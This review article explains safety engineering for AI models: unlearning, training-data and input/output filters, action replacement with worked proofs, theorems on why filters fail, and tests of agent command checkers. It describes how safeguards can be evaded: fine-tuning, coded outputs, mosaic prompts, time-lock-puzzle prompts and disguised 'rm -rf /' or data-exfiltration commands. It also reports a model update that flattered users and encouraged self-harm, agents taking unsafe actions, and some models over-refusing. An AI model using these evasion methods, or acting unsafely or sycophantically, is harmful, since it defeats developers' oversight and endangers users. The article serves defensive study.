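# Safety engineering for AI models: unlearning hazardous knowledge, restricting capabilities, filtering, and replacing unsafe actions

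## The techniques and the ways they are tested

AI developers use technical safeguards to limit how much their models can help someone who wants to cause serious harm. The main concern is hazardous knowledge, which is information in a model that could seriously help someone with a project such as building a biological weapon or planning a large cyberattack. Some safeguards change the model itself, while others add checks around an unchanged model.

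Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to alter a known virus so that it kills more of the people it infects. The developer has several chances to stop the answer. Before training, it could have removed the relevant papers from the training data so that the model never learned the method. After training, it could have changed the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) so that the model loses the method or declines to give it. When the request arrives, a separate program could read it and block it, and another could read the answer and withhold it. Some models also act as agents that run code, send messages or place orders. If an agent tried to buy materials from a supplier, a check on its actions could stop the purchase and substitute a harmless action.

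*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from a group based at MIT, places most of these measures in a subcategory called "model safety engineering". The paper sorts 831 measures against AI risk into 23 subcategories. The measures come from 13 documents, including government reports, standards guidance and a Californian bill. The paper defines model safety engineering as technical methods that "constrain model behaviors and protect against exploitation and vulnerabilities". Its examples are capability restriction, unlearning of hazardous knowledge, filters on inputs and outputs, action replacement, training against adversarial attacks, defence in depth, safety analysis protocols and hierarchical auditing. The subcategory holds 38 measures (5% of the total) from 7 of the 13 documents, while testing and auditing holds 127 measures from 12 documents.

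These figures count proposals. Saeri and colleagues did not assess how well any measure works, what it costs or how it interacts with the others, and they caution that how often a measure appears in the documents need not reflect its importance or use. The subcategory's boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. Removing harmful text from training data falls under data governance, and some content filtering falls under content safety. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) describe training a model so that modifying it later for malicious ends becomes too costly, a measure that is not in the scheme. All of these measures are relevant to the virus request, so it makes sense to treat them together.

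The taxonomy is also based on what documents recommend, which may differ from what companies do after something goes wrong. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the responses to AI incidents in 6,893 news texts. About 40% of the labels (9,629 of 23,994) fell into subcategories that they had to add, for responses such as withdrawing a feature, going to court or denying responsibility. News coverage is a skewed sample, and the responses it reports may not have worked.

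### The techniques

Capability restriction is any technical limit on what a model, or the system around it, can be made to do. Most of the other techniques are ways of achieving it.

Filtering the training data means removing documents that would teach the model something dangerous. Developers do this with keyword lists and trained classifiers, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. But papers on pathogens that teach something dangerous may also help a model assist with vaccines. And a model may still piece together a dangerous method from documents that each look harmless.

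Unlearning is further training of a finished model, meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. It usually uses a forget set, which is text whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text on which the model should perform as well as before. Researchers have also tried to find and edit the parameters that encode the knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes this approach, along with tests on held-out data to check that the knowledge is gone.

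Adversarial training makes a model harder to trick. The developer writes or generates jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and trains the model to handle them properly. Developers can only train against attacks they know of, so they and the attackers keep responding to each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, calls this a cat-and-mouse game.

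From here on, "filter" means a component outside the model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. It uses a classifier, a trained model that judges whether content is harmful. The classifier may be a general language model instructed to look for harmful content, a smaller model the developer has trained for the job, or a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations while it runs. When a filter blocks a request to a strong model, the service can send the request to a less capable fallback model, which answers instead.

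Action replacement checks each action an agent proposes and substitutes a safe one if the check fails. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes this from action projection, which picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, and from action masking, which offers the agent only safe actions. All three need a safety model, a description of the system good enough to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

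Defence in depth means using several safeguards together so that one can stop what another misses. A common arrangement combines a model trained to refuse harmful requests with one filter on its inputs and another on its outputs.

### Suppression and removal

Some techniques remove a capability, so that the model cannot answer the virus question, while others only suppress it, so that the model could still answer but doesn't. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) make this distinction central in *Position* and say that most current methods suppress. Filters do so by design. Refusal training does so in practice, since the model still holds the answer and may give it if the question is worded differently. Filtering the training data and unlearning are both meant to remove knowledge, but Siddiqui and colleagues point to evidence that unlearned models keep traces from which the lost knowledge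 can return.

A model that fails a virology exam may lack the knowledge or may have it and fail to produce it, and ordinary tests do not distinguish these cases well. Researchers therefore run relearning tests, in which they train an unlearned model a little further and measure how much knowledge returns. If a short course of training restores much more than the training texts contained, the model still had the knowledge. The field uses its terms loosely on this point. For example, the entry on unlearning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to suppressing harmful capabilities in one sentence and to removing them in the next.

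Even complete removal affects only the knowledge stored in the weights. A model that never learned any virology can still read a virology paper a user pastes into the prompt or one it finds with a search tool. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list this as an unsolved problem. They suspect that a model without the relevant knowledge would search less effectively than one with it, as human novices do compared with experts, but they know of no direct test in large models.

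### Three layers, and the case against leaving it to alignment

Siddiqui and colleagues sort the methods into three layers, which follow the life of a model.

The data layer controls what the model trains on. It works only if the developer finds nearly all the texts that teach a capability. If the developer misses some, they have to retrain the model, which is very expensive. The learning layer, which includes refusal training, unlearning and adversarial training, changes the model's weights or internal representations. It can work with an incomplete set of examples, but someone who can train the model further can often reverse it.

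The system layer puts controls around the model while people use it. Most of these controls rely on classifiers, so they are probabilistic, but a few can give firm guarantees. For instance, information-flow control labels each text an agent reads by how much the system should trust it, and can block the agent from a bank account whenever its output depends on untrusted text. The guarantee holds only if the labels are right, and tracing the influence of each text can take more computation than generating the answer.

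Siddiqui and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context because a good answer for a teacher may be a bad one for somebody else. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control, as Siddiqui and colleagues define it, sets hard limits that apply in every context, so detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be prohibited for everyone.

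One objection is that a perfectly aligned model would refuse such requests anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that a model can be persuaded to comply when its judgement depends on context, and that the stakes are high enough to need a second safeguard. Another objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove cleanly. They grant much of this, but reply that making a capability harder to access still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited money and skill. That reply is persuasive, but it lowers the aim from preventing access to making it harder.

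They also conjecture that capability control, more than alignment, causes most of the performance loss that developers attribute to safety training. They point to models' tendency to refuse harmless requests, but this evidence is only suggestive.

The distinction is useful but less clear in practice, because many of the same training methods serve both goals. Developers also sometimes want limits that depend on the user. For example, the Frontier Model Forum describes giving verified medical researchers a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, for work on vaccines. Developers could make this exception with a filter, but not with an absolute prohibition in the model's weights.

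### Hosted and open-weight models

The attacks a safeguard must withstand depend on who holds the model's weights. A hosted model runs on machines that a company controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model.

An attacker on a hosted model can usually do little except send it text and read its replies. The company can watch for misuse, close accounts, adjust its filters and withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that has more than 3 million downloads a month and cannot be recalled.

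An attacker running an open-weight model can leave out the filters. The only remaining protection is in the weights, and the attacker can try to remove that too by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, deleting parts of it, or merging it with another model. Even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens safeguards. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make the work laborious. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives such changes. In 2024, Gipiškis and colleagues still classed tamper-resistant safeguards as experimental.

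Some cases fall between the two settings. A company may let customers fine-tune a hosted model through its interface. This gives them some of an attacker's tools but not the weights, and the company can screen the data they send. Theft of a hosted model's weights is another such case, because the thief would get the model without its filters. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the security of AI data centres may not stop the most capable attackers. Protection inside the weights therefore has some value for hosted models too.

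### What the tests measure

The most direct measure is the harmful success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that end in the harmful answer or action. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. What an attack achieves also matters. A universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a field, is far more serious than a trick that extracts a single answer.

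For open-weight models, it is more informative to measure how much effort an attack takes. Researchers count training steps, amount of text, computing power or hours of work, and have not settled on one unit. The choice of unit can mislead. Casper and colleagues observe that a defence sounds strong if it survives thousands of training steps, but running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

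Every safeguard also makes a model less useful. Part of this loss is in general ability, which researchers measure by comparing the model's scores on ordinary tests before and after the change. It is especially important to test subjects close to the hazardous one, since a model that has lost dangerous knowledge of virology may also have lost some of its harmless knowledge of the subject.

Safeguards also produce false positives, which are harmless requests or actions that they block. Because most requests are harmless, even a low false positive rate can block many of them. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter threshold blocks more of both. Tests often report the share of harmful requests that succeed, but a system could reduce that rate to zero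 by refusing everything, so it means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

The last measure is how much computation a technique needs, along with the delay users notice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, among classifiers, language models working from instructions generally need the most computation, purpose-trained classifiers need less, and linear probes need the least.

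Evidence on these measures comes from mathematical proofs and from tests. Proofs give the firmest conclusions, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that proofs about a model's safety assume that conditions in use match those in testing, and that the methods do not yet scale to large models. Gipiškis and colleagues compare benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, with red-team tests, in which people or programs systematically try to defeat a safeguard. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, but public ones cannot include the most sensitive questions about weapons. Red-team tests cost more but can be more accurate when the attackers are varied.

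| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | That a safeguard holds wherever the assumptions are true, or that no safeguard of a certain type can work | Whether a real system meets the assumptions |
| Controlled experiments | How much one change alters the measures when the rest stays fixed | Whether an attack that nobody ran would succeed |
| Red-team tests | That particular attackers got through, and with how much effort | That a safeguard is secure because they failed |
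| Records of public use | How a safeguard treats real users, and which attacks turn up | How much harmful use went unnoticed |
| Expert judgement and risk models | Which safeguards specialists trust, and what their estimates imply for overall risk | Whether the estimates are right |

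## Proofs about action replacement and the limits of filters

Action replacement is one of the few AI safeguards that come with a proof that they work. The proof comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A robot or self-driving car can crash while it learns, so its developer may need every action to be safe from the start of training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets out the conditions under which checking each action achieves this. The best-known theorems about filters on language models instead describe what no filter can do.

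### Checking a car's next move

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 14 m ahead, and full braking slows it by 5 m/s every second. A learned driving program picks an acceleration, holds it for one second, and then picks again. If it picks 2 m/s², the car covers 11 m in that second and does not hit the obstacle. But the car is then moving at 12 m/s and needs another 14.4 m to stop, or 25.4 m in total, so braking can no longer prevent a crash.

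A useful check therefore has to cover more than the next second. If the car holds an acceleration a for one second and then brakes fully, it needs 20 + 2.5a + 0.1a² metres to stop. That distance is 14 m or less when a is between −5 m/s² (full braking) and about −2.7 m/s². Coasting (20 m) and braking gently at −2 m/s² (15.4 m) both fail.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives definitions that fit any system of this sort. The safety function φ(s, a) takes the system's state s (here the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle) and a proposed action a. It equals 1 if the check verifies that the action is safe in that state, and 0 otherwise. An action is provably safe in a state if φ equals 1, which for the car means accelerations from −5 to about −2.7 m/s². A state is provably safe if it has at least one such action. The car's state is provably safe because full braking would stop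 it in 10 m. If the obstacle were 9 m away, the state would not be provably safe, even though the car had not yet hit anything.

The safety function may reject an action that would have turned out fine, but it must never pass an unsafe one. It usually computes a set of states that includes every state the action could lead to, allowing for disturbances such as wind. It passes the action only if every state in that set is safe and has a provably safe action available from it.

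The replacement function ψ(s) returns a provably safe action for the current state s. The system carries out the agent's action a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise.

The proof is by induction. Assume that the system starts in a provably safe state. At least one provably safe action then exists, and the rule ensures that the system takes one, either the agent's own or the replacement. Since φ passes an action only when every state it could lead to is safe and has a provably safe action, the next state is provably safe too. The same reasoning applies at each step until the end of the run, where the last state only has to be safe because no action follows it. The guarantee holds however the agent chooses its actions, even if it is untrained or trying to crash.

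### Replacement, projection and masking

The replacement function either picks one of the provably safe actions at random, with equal probability, or hands control to a failsafe controller, a simple program that engineers have verified in advance, such as one that always brakes fully. A failsafe controller needs only one safe action, while random sampling may require the system to work out the whole set first, which can take too long in a moving car. However, random sampling lets a learning agent try a wider variety of safe actions.

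Projection finds the nearest safe action by solving a small optimisation problem, which requires a measure of distance between actions. There is an obvious measure for accelerations, but not for an agent's choice between sending an email and deleting a file.

When actions are separate options, the system masks them by checking every option, setting the probability of each unverified one to zero, and scaling up the rest to add up to 1. For continuous actions, the paper proposes scaling the agent's whole range down to the safe range, but its formula requires the two ranges to have the same centre. The car's ranges do not, because its safe range lies at the braking end of its whole range.

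All these methods keep the car from crashing, but they leave it in different positions a second later:

| Method | Acceleration carried out | Speed after 1 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by failsafe | −5 m/s² | 5 m/s | 6.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Replacement by random sampling | Any safe value, for example −4 m/s² | 6 m/s | 6 m | 3.6 m |
| Projection | About −2.7 m/s² | 7.3 m/s | 5.35 m | 5.33 m |
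| Masking | The agent's choice between −5 and −2.7 m/s² | 5 to 7.3 m/s | 5.35 to 6.5 m | 2.5 to 5.33 m |

Projection stays closest to the action the agent chose, but it leaves the car with 2 cm to spare, and the car must now brake fully. The failsafe slows the car more than necessary but leaves it a wide range of safe actions for the next step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that projection also left few safe actions in its simulations, where replacement did best on average.

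### Where the idea came from

Engineers corrected the output of running systems before anyone applied the idea to learning agents. Early methods halted a program that was about to break a rule, and later ones suppressed or inserted actions. Neither approach suits a traffic light, which has to show a signal at every moment. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) therefore proposed a "shield", a small component that corrects a system's output immediately, only when necessary and as little as possible. At a busy crossing, a shield can enforce the simple rule that both roads must never have a green light at once, even if the controller is too complicated to verify.

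In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) attached a shield to a learning agent. They put it either before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions (masking), or after the agent, where it overrides unsafe ones (replacement). To compute the shield, they imagine a game in which the environment can make any move permitted by a model of it, and the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The shield allows only actions after which the system can still be sure of winning.

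One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Water may flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and once the valve opens it has to stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes no more than it must. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. But if the shield corrects every unsafe action during training, the agent may never learn to avoid such actions, so the shield has to stay in place afterward.

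### What the guarantee needs

The proof is only as reliable as the safety function, which depends on a model of the system. The model can be much simpler than reality, as long as it covers everything relevant the real system could do. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². It then needs 16.7 m to stop and hits the obstacle, although the check had classed its state as provably safe. An engineer can guard against this by assuming weaker brakes. If the assumed worst case is 4 m/s², the check allows only accelerations from −4 to about −3.3 m/s². Each such precaution also rules out some actions that would have been safe, and a check that allowed for every conceivable failure would never let the car drive.

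Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into their game. If the environment does something the model doesn't include, the system counts as winning and the guarantee no longer holds. The system must also observe its own state to within a known margin of error, so an autonomous car needs verified sensors as well as a verified check.

The guarantee also needs a definition of "unsafe" that a program can check. For a car, the program can compare two distances, but driving researchers often settle for a weaker definition, that the car must never cause a crash, because no check can stop another driver from hitting it. Finding the safe states also takes a lot of computation, and one precise method becomes impractical once a system has more than four state variables.

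Open-ended language tasks rarely come with either the model or the definition. For an agent that answers a laboratory's emails, a model of its surroundings would have to cover what the recipients know and what they might do after reading a message. No such model exists, and a filter that allowed for every possible reaction would block almost every message. There is also no test for "helps somebody build a weapon" that a program can apply as reliably as it compares two distances.

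Some parts of an agent's work are easier to control. For example, a developer can restrict the agent's payments to accounts on an approved list, and refusing to pay is usually a good enough failsafe. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a general version of this point. It compares a guard, which examines a program before it runs, with a monitor, which observes each action and can stop it. If the rule is a list of forbidden actions, a monitor can enforce it with no violations and no false positives, but no guard can do so for arbitrary programs by examining their text.

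The monitor loses this advantage when the forbidden act is delivering a certain kind of message, because it then has to classify the message. For an agent that buys laboratory supplies, a monitor could reliably block every item on a list of banned substances, but it would have to judge meaning and purpose to tell whether an order for ordinary equipment serves a weapons project.

### Why no program can fully judge meaning

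*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) separates rules about a text's form, such as a ban on certain words, from rules about its meaning, such as a ban on instructions for committing a crime. A program can check form perfectly, but meaning is hard to check, most clearly when the text is itself a program.

Suppose a filter must block any program that would delete a user's files, and someone writes a program that runs a calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation ends. To classify this program correctly, the filter would have to work out whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can correctly sort all programs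 by what they do.

Amer and colleagues give a more general version of this result. If a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. For an undecidable rule, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Using another language model as the filter does not help, because a language model is also an algorithm.

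These theorems assume programs of unlimited length running on machines with unlimited memory. Real models produce texts of limited length, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the result does not strictly apply to them. A fixed length limit allows only finitely many texts, so a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous list that labels each text permitted or forbidden, but nobody has a general method for producing the list. The theorems also do not measure how often a filter errs in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted, though no single method finds such a filter in every case.

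The car's safety function is also inexact, so it rejects whatever it cannot verify. A filter could similarly release only texts from an approved list, but Glukhov and colleagues note that the model would then work as a large lookup table. Such caution slows a car somewhat, but it removes most of a chatbot's usefulness. Amer and colleagues add that blocking more is not automatically safer, because the blocked answers might include a warning or a remedy that somebody needs.

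Glukhov and colleagues give a different argument for texts of limited length. They assume that a model can rewrite its answers in any code a user describes, and that the filter sees only the coded answer and does not know which codes the user can read. They also assume that a harmful text is still forbidden when coded. Since any innocent-looking text stands for a forbidden one in some code, the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

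The logic is sound, but the assumptions are very strong. The argument allows any code, including one in which "good morning" stands for a complete recipe. A user who had that code would already have the recipe and would learn nothing from the model. A more realistic attacker needs a code that works even when they don't know the answer in advance, and a model that applies it without mistakes. The result also covers only filters that see just the output. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover filters that read the request and the answer together, although they expect such filters to face the other difficulties.

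### Harmless pieces and harmful wholes

A filter that judges single answers perfectly could still fail if it checks one conversation at a time, because a user can ask for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests "mosaic prompts" and use malicious software as their example. Its components may all be ordinary functions, and the harm comes from how somebody combines them.

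In the most extreme case, a model is allowed only two different replies. If it follows instructions well enough, a user could let one reply stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. This version also requires the filter to let the instructions through.

How much the argument matters in practice depends on what the attacker already knows. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet gives nothing away, even though any weapon design can be written with them. The attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, although the model may be able to help with that too. Splitting a request is most useful to people who already have some expertise. The argument also assumes that nobody connects the separate conversations. A company that looks for patterns across an account's whole history has a better chance of detecting the attack, unless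 the attacker spreads the requests over several accounts.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies usually want a filter to be much smaller than the model behind it, since a large one would add cost and delay. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference in size can make the filter fail. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method from the 1990s that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

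In the standard puzzle, the solver receives a number r and a large number n, and must square r repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. As far as anyone knows, the squarings have to happen one after another, so extra computers do not help. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut: they know the two primes, p and q, whose product is n, so they can replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

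In a toy version, p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 16. The maker finds that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and computes 2^4 = 16 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, the maker can set a puzzle in moments that takes a long time to solve.

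Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes text makes many random choices between possible words. The attacker replaces those choices with a puzzle and an encrypted request, which both look random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. A model built for the purpose can recover the choices, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

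The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that the filter has far less computing time than the model, and that the filter cannot inspect the model's weights while the model is in use. Harmless prompts must also be varied enough for a harmful one to hide among them. Letting the filter rewrite prompts does not necessarily solve the problem, because a related theorem covers filters that make limited edits, provided a hidden mark in the text can survive those edits.

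The theorem proves only that some models exist that no such filter can protect, and Ball and colleagues concede that theirs may behave in a contrived way. In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to impose a filter on models it cannot inspect. The filter would then have to work for all of them, so one counterexample is enough to rule it out. This is a good argument against a universal filter, but it is weaker when a company filters its own model, because the company can study how that model behaves and read its internal activations. The linear probes that some developers use read these activations, so the theorem does not cover them.

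Ball and colleagues' result on output filters holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but it needs another assumption, that the harm in an answer is so well hidden that recognising it takes far more computation than the filter can perform. Their example is a complex business plan that would quietly exclude certain clients. They also point out that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a bomb are much closer to this easy case.

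Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The mathematics shows only that a filter much weaker than the model will fail in the worst case, not how much a given developer should spend. Quanta Magazine's headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) also overstates the results, because the theorems hold only under certain conditions.

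### Raising an attacker's costs

The usual reply to these results is that a filter does not have to be perfect to be useful. Fred Cohen proved a similar theorem in the 1980s, showing that no algorithm can identify every computer virus. Antivirus software is still useful because most viruses are not the ones in his proof. Glukhov and colleagues accept this reasoning and agree that better classifiers make attacks harder. They want developers to treat misuse as a security problem by limiting what each user can access and monitoring what users do.

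Amer and colleagues make the reply more precise with a formula. Let α be the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets something forbidden past the filter, and λ the smallest loss that would follow. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. If one use in a million comes from an attacker, one attack in a hundred succeeds and each success does $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is at least $100 per use. A filter that let attacks succeed only a tenth as often would still be far from perfect, but it would cut this lower bound to $10.

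The formula also shows a weakness in the reply. A filter's average accuracy on ordinary requests is a very poor guide to σ, because attackers choose their requests to get through. σ can also change suddenly, because a universal jailbreak that may have taken weeks to find can be used in minutes by anyone who obtains a copy. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore protects best when attackers don't share their methods or when the developer can block a method soon after it spreads.

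## Experiments on limiting and replacing an agent's actions

### Two control tasks

The proof for action replacement guarantees safety, but it doesn't cover how well the agent still does its job. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures this on two simulated tasks. In one, a motor has to balance a pendulum upright. In the other, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone can only rise, sink, tilt and move sideways, so six numbers describe its state.

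The experiments combined replacement, projection and masking with five common learning algorithms, and ran each combination with ten random seeds. No agent with a check broke the safety rule during or after training. In the final quadrotor tests, unchecked agents from three of the algorithms had violation rates of 94% to 96%, while one unchecked agent, which used a version of the PPO algorithm that picks from a fixed list of actions, had no violations.

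Replacement did best on average with the quadrotor, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better. Across the five algorithms, agents whose unsafe actions were replaced with random safe ones averaged about −0.18, compared with −0.24 for projection. The safety check also corrected actions in only about 8% of steps, compared with 37% for projection. Projection leaves the drone at the edge of what is safe, as it did with the braking car, so the next action is more likely to need correcting. But the order varied between algorithms, with masking doing best for one and projection beating random replacement for another.

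Performance also depends on what the agent learns from each intervention. If the system replaces an unsafe action without telling the agent, the agent attributes the safe action's good result to the unsafe action it proposed. A penalty for each intervention corrects this. With the fixed-list version of PPO and a failsafe controller, the penalty cut interventions from 41% of steps to 1% and improved the score from −0.34 to −0.19. The penalty helped on average, but with the other version of PPO, the score dropped from −0.27 to −0.31 even though interventions fell from 27% to 8%.

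Another option is to train the agent on the safe action as if it had chosen that action itself. This worked badly for PPO with random replacement, because PPO is designed to learn from actions the agent actually chose. The check still had to replace the agent's action in more than 80% of steps.

The perfect safety record mainly confirms that the software met the proof's assumptions. The ranking of the methods is new information, but it comes from two small tasks. The paper argues that the results probably carry over to real machines, because engineers often describe a complicated machine with a simple model plus an allowance for disturbances. This is plausible for drones and cars, but the quadrotor experiment used a simplified flight model and needed a description of the safe states in a form that takes too much computation for much larger systems. The ranking has very little bearing on an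 agent that sends emails and edits files, because nobody can compute its safe states.

### Checking an agent's commands

Language-model agents act by calling tools, for example to run a command, edit a file or send data to a website. A checker can sit between the agent and its tools and judge each call before anything happens. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes an open-source checker that works as follows:

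1. The agent proposes a tool call. The software that runs the agent holds the call back and records the tool, its settings and the exact text of the command.
2. The checker undoes common disguises. For instance, "rm -rf /" deletes everything on a machine, and an agent could hide it by storing "rm" under another name first. The checker rewrites such commands in plain form without running them.
3. It compares each version of the command with 42 patterns that indicate risk and 170 rules. The most serious match counts.
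4. It looks at the agent's earlier actions for seven dangerous sequences. One is reading a secret file, encoding it and sending it to an outside address, where each step might look harmless alone.
5. If the rules leave doubt, a language model can give a second opinion. This step is optional.
6. The checker returns a verdict. "Allow" and "warn" both let the action go ahead, "block" stops it, and "review" refers it to a person or a second set of rules.

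The verdict is "review" if the checker fails and "allow" if no rule matches. Unlike the car's safety function, the checker therefore allows any dangerous action that its rules do not cover.

AgentTrust has 37 rules that suggest safer commands, but it does not replace the agent's actions. A suggestion never changes the verdict, and the agent has to propose the new command itself.

Yang tested the checker on 300 written scenarios, 50 in each of six categories such as file operations and data leaks. By Yang's own labels, the checker should allow 133 of the actions, warn about 38 and block 129. The rules alone gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time. They let through 7 of the 129 dangerous actions and flagged 3 of the 133 safe ones. Yang also ran several alternatives on the same scenarios, including NeMo Guardrails, a framework from Nvidia built mainly for chatbots, and DeepSeek-V3, a general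 language model from late 2024:

| Checker | Dangerous actions let through | Safe actions flagged | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 88.4% | 0% | 0.05 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, using DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 96.2% | 3,558 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1,345 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.72 ms |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |

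With the language model added, the system catches most of the unsafe actions that the rules miss, but it flags about four times as many safe actions as the rules alone and takes more than a second longer on a typical check. A programmer who watches the agent and keeps backups may prefer the rules alone, while a company whose agent can delete customer records should probably accept the delay.

The accuracy figures are probably too high. Yang used the 300 scenarios to develop the rules, and an early expansion from 22 rules to 68 raised accuracy on them from 44.3% to 94.0%. A second set of 630 scenarios was meant to be more independent, but when one of them exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario in the test. The paper gives the accuracy on this set as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another. The step that undoes disguises still clearly helps. In the comparison that gives 95.4%,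 removing it raised the share of dangerous actions the rules let through from 6.4% to 15.7%.

The search for dangerous sequences accounted for most of the delay but made no measurable difference on either set. Each scenario is a single action, so there were no sequences to detect and the search's value remains unknown.

Some of the remaining errors show the limits of rules that check only a command's text. One command in the tests uploads whatever data another program passes to it, so its text is the same whether it uploads a holiday photo or a list of passwords. Commands disguised in several layers also got past the checker, because it decoded only the outer layer. Since the rules are public, an attacker could look for more gaps like these. Yang assumes that the agent itself is not trying to get past the checker, and a separate field of research studies how to oversee agents that might.

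### Limits fixed in advance

Developers can also limit an agent before it starts work. A permission list specifies the tools, files, accounts and addresses the agent may use. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which programs can reach only certain files and parts of the network. Both work without interpreting commands. For example, if an agent's database password only allows reading, no command can delete records with that password, even if the command is disguised.

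These limits are blunt, though. In Yang's example, an agent leaks a customer database without leaving its sandbox, through a connection it has permission to use. Tighter permissions would prevent the leak but might also stop the agent from sending customers their invoices. The fixed limits and the checker therefore cover different failures. Yang recommends combining the checker with a sandbox, passwords that give the agent only the access it needs, a log of its actions, and human review of anything irreversible.

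Of these, human review may matter most, because it affects how the agents themselves behave.

### Whether agents find the safe way

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when an ordinary task turns out to be risky. For example, an agent told to switch off devices in a house may find a refrigerator and a security camera among them. If the request leaves the choice of devices open, the agent can leave those two on and still complete the task. If the user wants every device off, the agent can't comply safely and should ask the user, suggest an alternative or refuse.

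Shang and colleagues started from 157 records of agents at work, none of which involved an attacker. They cut off each record at the point where the risk appeared or just before the agent acted on it, then changed one detail at a time, such as how many people the action would affect. This gave 1,249 test cases. Twenty models each wrote the next thought and action, and a panel of three language models judged the results.

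| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

The leading models usually choose a safe way to do the task when there is one, and rarely refuse. When there is none, they most often propose an alternative, in 27% to 31% of cases. The open-weight models more often carry out the request. Some open-weight models with extra safety training refuse more often even when they could finish the task safely.

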